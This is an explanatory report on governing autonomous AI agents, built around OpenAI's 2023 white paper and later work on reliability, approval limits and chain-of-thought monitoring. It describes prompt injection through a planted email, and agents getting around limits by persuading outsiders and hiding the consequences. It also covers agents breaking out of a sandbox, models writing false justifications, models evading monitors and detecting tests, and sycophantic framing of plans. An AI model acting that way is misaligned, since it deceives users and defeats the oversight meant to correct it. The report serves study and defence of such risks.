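# Safety practices for AI agents that act with little human supervision

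## What an AI agent is and who is responsible for it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with only loose human supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of model that answers questions in a chatbot. A chatbot's answer goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output can go straight to another computer as a command, a payment or an email. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

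Agents are useful because they can act without a person checking each step, but this also makes them risky. One mistake can lead to several more before anyone notices, and by then people may disagree about whose mistake it was. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, addresses both problems. It defines an agent and the parties involved with it, then proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable.

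### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Given this goal, the agent plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, pick an expense category, and file the claim in the company's system. To file the claim, it makes a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, in this case the expense software. The software returns a result that flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of what the cap is or what other rules might apply, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, changes the plan, and continues until it finishes or needs to ask again.

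The language model in an agent only produces text. Other software, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (Bolin calls the scaffold a harness). The scaffold assembles a long prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. In Bolin's example, the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model returns an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool request.

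Since the scaffold carries out the agent's actions, it is also a natural place to stop them. It can refuse a tool call, or send an approval request and hold the call until a human agrees. It can also run the agent's commands inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them from reaching other systems. But a sandbox may not cover every tool. The one Bolin describes covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

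The loop also exposes agents to prompt injection, the best-known attack on them. Tool results go into the same prompt as the user's instructions, so an outsider who can get text into those results can try to give the agent orders. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox opens an email that tells it to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply.

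A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. A user can read it to see where an agent went wrong, but Shavit and colleagues warn that models sometimes do not rely on the reasoning they write, so a sensible-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the agent is behaving sensibly.

### Why "agent" is a matter of degree

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its guidance for organisations, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Some bodies define agents by whether they have tools. NIST (2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one generative model and scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. Anthropic needed a definition it could measure in its own usage data, and likewise chose an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This kind of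 test is easy to apply, but it puts a chatbot with one search tool in the same class as a system that runs a company's procurement, even though the two need different amounts of care.

Shavit and colleagues define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments ...", and they break it into four components.

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. A system that answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than a classifier that can only sort those questions into "programming" and "law".
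- Environmental complexity is how complicated the setting can get before the system stops succeeding: how many fields, parties and tools it involves, and over how long a period. An expert at every board game has more of it than an expert at chess alone.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff beat a rule-based automated system here, because they can deal with a request that nobody foresaw.
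- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goal with little human help. A car with level 3 automation, which drives itself under certain conditions, has more of it than an ordinary car.

The expense agent rates higher on some of these than on others. Its goal is modest, but its environment is fairly messy, with photos, company software and a policy document stored on a drive. It adapts when the hotel claim is rejected. Its independent execution in this task is limited because it stops to ask.

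One reason to prefer a scale is that adding components can make the same model more agentic. Shavit and colleagues note that web browsing helps with adaptability and running code helps with independent execution. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) similarly treat scaffolding as a way to make a model more agentic, and they do not count the underlying model as an agent. The other reason is that AI systems change over time. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. A fixed definition based on that year's systems would have become outdated, whereas a scale lets precautions increase as systems become more agentic.

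Agenticness in this sense does not depend on consciousness, a human-like manner or a robot body. Shavit and colleagues mostly assume that humans set the goals. Institutions use the terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" differently. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, reserves "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for several agents working in coordination. The white paper and much of the safety literature use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

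The four components don't clearly separate what a system can do without help, which is what independent execution describes, from what somebody lets it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats what an agent is allowed to do as a design decision. Even with the same model and environment, a developer can choose how much the agent does without involving its user. IMDA divides this decision into the agent's action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can touch, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides what to do within that range, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a human is involved. Human involvement ranges from approving every action to letting the agent run alone, possibly with an audit afterwards.

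Separating action-space from autonomy is useful because each of the two standard precautions limits one of them. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, shrinks the action-space. Requiring the agent to ask for approval reduces its autonomy. The company in the expense example could let the agent read the policy folder freely but still make it ask before filing a claim. An agent with wide access and high autonomy is worrying when its model isn't reliable enough for either, and the technology doesn't prevent a careless buyer from setting one up.

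### Developer, deployer and user

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties who decide those settings. The model developer trains the model, which broadly sets what it can do and how it tends to behave. The system deployer builds and runs the larger system around the model, including its standing instructions, tool connections and interface. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its goal. The others involved are the compute provider, which operates the chips the agent runs on, and third parties the agent deals with, such as a person who receives its email or a website that takes its booking.

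One company can fill several roles, and several companies can share one. The white paper's example is a scheduling assistant that an outside firm builds on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI trained the model, so it is the model developer. OpenAI also serves the model and connects it to tools such as a place to run code, while the outside firm writes the instructions, designs the interface and supplies the template for invitations, so the two are deployers together. If the firm trains the model further on its own data, it may take on part of the developer's role as well. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. (IMDA cuts this more finely, and in its scheme the "deployer" may be an organisation that bought the agent from a separate system provider.)

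The roles alone do not determine how much responsibility each party has. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor using it. If a company markets the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company, since its users have no way to check the diagnosis.

The parties also differ in how much of an agent's activity they can see. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer generally has access to everything an agent outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what concerns its own service. A flight-booking site, for example, sees the booking but not the conversation that led to it. The model's developer may also know little about the job the agent is doing, even though it shaped the model's behaviour. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to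 group the separate requests it receives from a customer's agent into a single session.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A person with enough hardware can then be deployer, user and compute provider at once, with no company between them and the model.

### The plane ticket to Japan

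In the white paper's central example, a user who does not live in Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund.

Shavit and colleagues list four parties who could have prevented an AI agent's unwanted airline purchase. The model developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following what users mean. The system deployer could have blocked the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to let the agent make purchases, since it was commonly known not to be fully reliable. Even the airline could have required a human's consent before completing the sale.

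These remedies have very different strengths and limits. A better model would help in every product built on it, but according to the white paper, no developer can currently guarantee how a model will behave. An approval request would very probably have caught this error, since few people would approve a flight when they wanted cream cheese, but it would also interrupt the user over every ordinary purchase. To be cautious, users need to know how unreliable the agent is, which the developer and the deployer are better placed to find out. The airline's check would work against any badly built agent, but only at that airline.

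Because there are so many possible remedies, each party can blame another. Shavit and colleagues fear that nobody will then have a reason to take precautions, or that blame will fall on a party who could not reasonably have prevented the harm. They want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. To achieve this, they propose an agreed baseline of practices that prudent developers, deployers and users are all expected to follow. After a harm, one can then ask which party departed from the baseline in a way that allowed it. Suppose the baseline required deployers to make their agents get the user's approval for any large purchase. If the cheesecake agent never asked, the deployer is at fault. If it asked, showed the price and destination clearly, and the user clicked yes without looking, the deployer can reasonably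 argue that it was not at fault.

The seven practices are a first draft of such a baseline. Shavit and colleagues distinguish them from the legal standard of care, though they hope that courts and legislators may draw on them. The white paper does not address what happens when everyone follows the baseline and the agent still buys the ticket. Nobody has departed from the baseline in that case, so ensuring that somebody is always accountable requires another rule. Shavit and colleagues say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability.

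The draft is also thinnest on the first of the four remedies. It recommends that developers give models cautious default behaviour, but it omits the technical methods for training a capable model that follows its user's goals. The stated reason is that those methods are changing too fast for anyone to agree on best practice. That reason is fair, but it is also convenient for a company that trains models, because anyone applying a baseline that covers little about training will tend to find departures from it among deployers and users.

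### Failures, vulnerabilities and abuses

The plane ticket is what Shavit and colleagues call a failure, meaning that the agent does not achieve its objective or achieves it in an unsatisfactory or harmful way. No one intended harm. The same is true of an example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts.

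A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker co-opt or undermine the agent, such as the one that prompt injection exploits. The Australian Signals Directorate describes another in a scenario where a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid friction. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's powers to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Least privilege would not have kept the attacker out of the tool, but it would have given the attacker much less power.

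Abuse means using an agent for harmful purposes, such as when a criminal uses one to scam strangers. The agent itself may be working perfectly.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from someone outside the IT team. The insider is abusing the agent, but can do so only because of a vulnerability in how the company set up the agent's permissions.

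The categories matter because a precaution that works for one can be useless against another. Asking for the user's approval works well in the plane ticket case, where the user wants the right thing and needs only a chance to object. It does not stop the scammer, who will approve every step. To prevent abuse, the check has to come from a party other than the user: the developer, the deployer, the compute provider or the affected third party.

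## OpenAI's 2023 white paper: limiting what an agent may do

Shavit and colleagues propose seven practices:

1. Evaluating suitability for the task: finding out whether the agent can do the job reliably before anyone depends on it.
2. Constraining the action-space and requiring approval: ruling some actions out and making a human authorise others.
3. Setting default behaviours: building in cautious habits for situations the user gave no instructions about.
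4. Legibility: showing the user what the agent is doing and why.
5. Automatic monitoring: having a second AI system review the agent's reasoning and actions.
6. Attributability: making it possible to trace an agent's actions to a responsible person.
7. Interruptibility: making sure that somebody can always turn the agent off.

The first three practices limit what an agent does, and the other four help people notice, trace and stop what it is doing. The white paper presents the practices as layers, so that one can catch an error that another misses. It also acknowledges that all seven together do not fully address the risks of 2023's systems, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. A large gap is that none of the seven covers protecting an agent from hijackers, so prompt injection falls mostly outside the list, although the white paper says it will probably need its own new practices.

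### Testing whether the agent suits the task

The white paper says that "either the system deployer or the user" should assess whether the agent can do the intended task reliably across the conditions it will meet. The duty is lighter when little is at stake and the interface makes the agent's limits clear. Assigning the duty to "either" party weakens a scheme meant to show who departed from the baseline, because a deployer can assume that its customers will test the agent for their own purposes, while the customers can assume that the deployer already has.

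One way to test an agent is to split its job into subtasks and test each one. An early OpenAI customer was building an agent on GPT-4 to troubleshoot problems with AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service. The customer divided the agent's work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote separate tests for each. Tests like these let developers see which part needs fixing. For jobs with too many subtasks to list, Shavit and colleagues suggest testing high-risk actions first, such as financial transactions.

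An agent can pass every subtask test and still fail to combine the subtasks, so the deployer also has to run it from end to end, in conditions as close as possible to real use. The white paper doesn't say how many runs are enough, but statistically, a deployer needs about 300 consecutive runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 100 runs. That result holds only for conditions like those in the test.

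Outside of tests, agents face a long tail of rare events, including some that arise only when agents deal with people or with each other. Shavit and colleagues noted that this problem had significantly slowed the deployment of self-driving cars and thought it might slow agents too. Coding agents have still spread quickly, perhaps because programmers can usually throw away bad code.

Developers and deployers also need to test how much harm the agent could cause if it worked well. A developer might test whether a model can write personalised propaganda or help with a cyberattack, and use the results to decide what other precautions the model needs.

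The white paper leaves open what counts as sufficient testing, which tests the developer should do instead of the deployer, and how to find failures that appear only when a particular person uses the agent. It also raises the question of when a user becomes responsible for harm caused by using an agent in a way its deployer never intended.

### How small errors add up

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, so errors that are rare at each step can make failure likely overall. The white paper makes this point in words, but it can also be written as a formula. If a task takes *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

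| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right fails about two out of every five 50-step tasks. To finish 99% of those tasks, it could make only about one error in every 5,000 steps.

Steps in a real run aren't independent. Agents can often recover from a mistake. For example, when a program crashes, the error message goes into the prompt and the agent fixes the bug in the next step. This makes long runs more reliable than the table implies. But a wrong assumption near the start can spoil everything after it, even if each later step is sensible on its own.

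Some failures also depend more on the task than on chance. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes this pattern in an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer with one narrow, repetitive job can test which group it falls into. For a general assistant that meets new tasks every day, the average success rate does little to predict whether it will succeed at the next one.

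### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's main measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it. To calculate the horizon, METR has agents attempt a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to the results and finds where the predicted success rate crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can safely run alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

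The 50% horizon is much longer than the 80% horizon. METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, gave 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In February 2026, the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in early March. Two days later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours.

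Requiring higher reliability shortens the time horizon more than the simple model of independent steps predicts. If the number of steps grew in proportion to task length, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth.

Even 80% is a low bar for unsupervised work. That may be enough for drafting code that a person will review, but a company could hardly let an agent pay invoices if one run in five went wrong. A 99% horizon would be more useful for such a job, but METR does not publish one. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

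The missing figure matters because rough estimates put GPT-5's 99% horizon far below 2 hours 17 minutes. Extending the kind of curve METR uses through GPT-5's two published horizons gives about half a minute, while the model of independent steps gives about two minutes. The true value could be quite different.

The published horizons are uncertain, especially for the strongest models. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. She explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR more often has to guess how long those would take a human. In the version that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. Switching to that version raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the model had not changed. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

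Two outside checks add to the doubt about the exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR treats as precisely known. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated speed of progress was much less sensitive, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation.

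Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that flat stretch, where a small change in the measured success rate can move the horizon a lot. This is also a good reason to distrust any 99% horizon extrapolated from the curve.

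### What happens on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Much real work has neither property. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

METR's newest evaluation adds longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's own researchers. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

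*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 report, estimates how often the agents its own researchers use completed research tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

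This is rapid improvement, but agents left alone with a two-to-four-hour task at OpenAI still failed more often than not, even though OpenAI's researchers are unusually experienced users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), and this could explain part of the improvement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

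The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reaches 80% success on four-hour tasks, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one.

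Part of that gap comes from measuring different things. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the field well could be up to ten times faster. The companies also use different models from the one on METR's chart. Even so, a deployer deciding how long to leave an agent unsupervised would do better to start from tests on the deployer's own work than from METR's horizon.

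### Ruling actions out and asking first

Shavit and colleagues say that while testing remains this immature, deployers and users may need to rely more on other practices, such as human approval for high-stakes actions. Their second practice includes several kinds of limits on what an agent may do.

The white paper suggests making some actions, such as controlling weapons, unavailable to the agent. Others, such as large, irreversible financial transactions, should require the user's explicit authorisation. If an agent runs for longer than intended, a time-out halts it until a human reviews its work and lets it continue. Network controls restrict the agent's contact with the outside world to channels that the deployer monitors, and a sandbox can help stop it from bypassing them.

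The developer can build a limit into the model, the deployer can write it into the scaffold or have a monitor enforce it, and the user can set it before starting the agent. It matters who sets the limit, because a model trained not to make payments will probably comply, but no developer can guarantee this. If the deployer never gives the agent a payment tool, the model's judgement matters much less.

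Regular reviews also help with compounding errors. If a competent person checks the work of the agent with 99% reliability per step every ten steps and repairs anything that has gone wrong, each unsupervised stretch has about a 90% chance of success, and a failure wastes at most ten steps of work instead of fifty. This gain depends on the person noticing the error and still being able to repair it. Deleting a file with no backup or completing a bank transfer may be impossible to undo by the next review, so those actions need approval beforehand.

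Every limit also makes the agent less useful, and the white paper acknowledges that deployers have to weigh safety against usefulness. It raises the question of how they should decide which actions need approval, given how reliable the model has proved to be. A simple rule would be to ask for approval whenever the expected loss that a review prevents exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose an agent gets one purchase in 1,000 wrong, a review takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. Asking is then worthwhile if a mistaken purchase would cost more than $1,250. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the threshold rises to $10,000, and most requests for approval are not worth the reviewer's time.

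Shavit and colleagues worry most about the catch rate. People can only approve an action sensibly if they understand its consequences, so the deployer has to give them enough context. They also need time to think, and someone with many requests has to answer each one quickly. The researchers fear that approval could become a "rubber stamp", a worry that constant permission requests from coding agents have since made familiar. They suggest a minimum review time for high-stakes actions as one possible remedy. They also ask whether some actions, such as forming a legal contract, should always need the user's approval, however reliable the agent becomes.

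### Why capable agents may get around limits

Limits written into software may work less well as agents become more capable, because each limit blocks a particular action and the agent may find another way to get the same result. In the white paper's example, an agent barred from an action emails someone other than its user and persuades them to take it. Sending email is allowed, so the agent breaks no hard-coded rule, and it may hide the consequences from its user. Shavit and colleagues think such workarounds are more likely if the model was not trained to respect the restriction.

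Network controls reduce the problem by forcing such messages through channels where someone might spot them. They cannot eliminate it when an agent's job is to correspond with people. A deployer could require approval for every outgoing email, but that would again create too many approval requests.

Shavit and colleagues also doubt that the sandboxes of 2023 were well suited to containing highly capable agents. That doubt gained force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Sandboxes are hard to test because a proper test gives a capable agent the chance to break out. The sandbox could be put inside a larger one, but the larger one would need testing too. The white paper leaves this problem open. It also raises the questions of how deployers can check that an agent obeys the limits set for it, and how to measure whether human oversight is meaningful.

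### Default behaviour

Users never specify everything they want. The white paper notes that people don't want to tell their life story just to get help baking a cake. The third practice makes the model developer mainly responsible for filling in what users leave out, with some help from the deployer. An agent could first ask the user about goals and preferences, then rely on common-sense assumptions for everything else, such as that users would rather not have their money spent.

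A more general default is to choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. This would have ruled out the plane ticket to Japan, since the agent could have bought cheesecake ingredients locally. A flat rule against spending money would not have worked, because the user had asked the agent to buy things. But the least disruptive action can be hard to identify. For example, skipping a security update disrupts nothing today but may allow a break-in next month.

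Agents should also ask questions when they are unsure what the user wants and the answer might change what they do. The expense agent did this when it stopped to ask about the company's policy. But too many questions make an agent tiresome to use, and the answers may contain private information that the deployer then has to protect.

Knowing more about the user doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave better either. Shavit and colleagues cite research in which AI systems gave answers that matched the user's apparent beliefs instead of the truth. An agent that does this might present a bad plan in a way that makes its user likely to approve it, which would also make approval requests a weaker safeguard.

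Users should usually be able to override a default by asking. The main exception is harm the user intends, which the white paper says an agent may need to refuse to carry out. Refusal is the only part of the first three practices that directly addresses a scammer who would approve every step. It depends on the model recognising the scam, which a user can make difficult by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces.

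### Developers' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since published rules of this kind for their models. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The September 2025 version added a rule that agents with a lot of autonomy should stay within a scope agreed with whoever gave them the task. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data exposed), and when the agent has to pause for clarification or approval. Under the Model Spec, models should also keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse.

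Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which relies more on the model's judgement. On a long task, Claude should avoid needless waiting, for instance by sending a question to a human and carrying on with other work, or by making choices that are easy to undo. It should take special care before a destructive action, when pausing is most likely to be worthwhile. It should also not take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for have forbidden, or would forbid if asked.

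Both documents go further than the white paper, which mentioned irreversible actions mainly as candidates for human approval. Under the newer rules, the model itself is supposed to identify actions that are hard to undo. This helps when a deployer did not foresee a dangerous action and so did not require approval for it. Of the two approaches, an agreed scope gives an outsider a definite standard for checking the agent's actions, but users will often leave it vague. A test of what people would forbid covers cases that nobody wrote down, but the model has to predict the answer, and it may be wrong exactly when it has misinterpreted the task.

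Both sets of rules depend on developers training their models to follow them, which leaves the same uncertainty that led Shavit and colleagues to recommend outside limits. Shavit and colleagues also ask how developers should balance defaults that conflict, such as finishing the job and avoiding disruption. Their last question is who is responsible for instilling good defaults when a deployer uses a model in a kind of agent that its developer never intended. Published rules help a little here, because the deployer can learn from them what behaviour the developer was aiming for. A deployer whose own instructions override those rules will have a harder time blaming the developer afterwards.

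## OpenAI's 2023 white paper: watching and stopping an agent

Limits and default rules mostly cover actions that somebody foresaw, and an agent may break them anyway, so somebody has to be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it. The white paper's practices for this are legibility, automatic monitoring and interruptibility.

### Showing the user what happened

Shavit and colleagues suggest that deployers make an agent legible by giving users a ledger, a running list of the agent's actions, along with the reasoning it wrote before each one. The expense agent's ledger would list the receipts the agent read, the policy it opened and the claim it filed. The reasoning might show why the agent put a hotel breakfast under meals instead of lodging.

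A ledger doesn't make the agent wait, so it can cover many more actions than approval requests can. But the user learns about each action only after it is done. Shavit and colleagues conclude that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A user can correct a wrong expense category the next morning. A ledger would also have listed the plane ticket to Japan, but that user found out about the ticket anyway, too late for a refund.

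The deployer can partly control how reversible an action is. If the scaffold holds outgoing emails for an hour, or moves deleted files to a folder that it empties monthly, the user has time to read the ledger and undo a mistake. The deployer can then drop some approval requests, provided that the user checks the ledger in time.

Shavit and colleagues also suggest showing users everything the agent receives from tools and other agents, because this can reveal an attack. A user who sees the planted email in the inbox example can work out why the agent tried to forward ten messages to a stranger.

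An agent can write more than its user can reasonably read. Even in 2023, agents could produce thousands of words per action. If an agent writes 2,000 words before each of 200 actions, its user has 400,000 words to read. The white paper leaves open how users could pick out the few actions most likely to be wrong.

Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is no substitute, because Shavit and colleagues expect it to make up a justification. Even an explanation written at the time can make a review worse. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies supervise their own coding agents. The agents submit their code with a write-up of what they did and why, and even skilled reviewers tend to accept the stated intent.

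The white paper also leaves open whether deployers should have to show users the agent's "internal monologue". According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic has several display modes, one of which returns the raw text. Google shows the full reasoning in its Agent Studio console but withholds it from software that calls the model directly. A deployer can't show users the full chain of thought if the model developer provides only summaries, so any such requirement would have to apply to the developer as well.

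### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Shavit and colleagues call the chain of thought "a convenient source of truth" about how an agent chose its action, but warn that nobody can fully rely on it yet. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. They have no easy way to observe that process, so they usually look for indirect signs of faithfulness.

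*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. It added mistakes to the chains of thought or paraphrased them, then checked whether the answers changed. If a model gives the same answer after a mistake is added to a step, it probably wasn't using that step. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

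Developers have since trained models specifically to write long reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that these models' reasoning is generally more faithful than that of earlier models, but not entirely faithful. One warning sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time.

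Anthropic tested reasoning models in April 2025 by planting hints in exam questions, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and left out the hint. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut could likewise record a false but plausible explanation in its ledger.

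These percentages may exaggerate how unfaithful the reasoning is. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

That is a fair criticism of the hint test as a measure of faithfulness, but a supervisor mainly needs to know whether the text reveals misbehaviour. This is usually called monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model can have one property without the other. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left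 out key factors.

### Why newer models are harder to read

Despite these flaws, many researchers think developers should try to keep the chain of thought readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading the chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour is imperfect but promising. They also think this opportunity is fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The paper's many authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI.

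OpenAI's research at first supported the optimistic half of that argument. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading models' reasoning can be far more effective than watching only their actions and outputs. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* added that a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning will have trouble keeping misbehaviour out of it.

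By September, there was less reason for that comfort. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is easier to misread than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI says that its evidence comes largely from such tests. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

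Astra's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports a decrease in OpenAI's standard tests too, not only in tests that push the model to hide. Better behaviour matters more than readable reasoning if it is real, but it is harder to confirm when the reasoning is less readable. Models may also recognise a test. Exame describes a November study in which six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions that OpenAI examined from real use of Codex.

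OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the way developers build a model affects how easily it can be monitored through its chain of thought. The researchers measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it does write. Better base models and some changes of architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text produced by other models could both increase control over the text. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as developers scale them up.

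AISI's tests support the same conclusion. Without writing out any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技. The best earlier model that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning.

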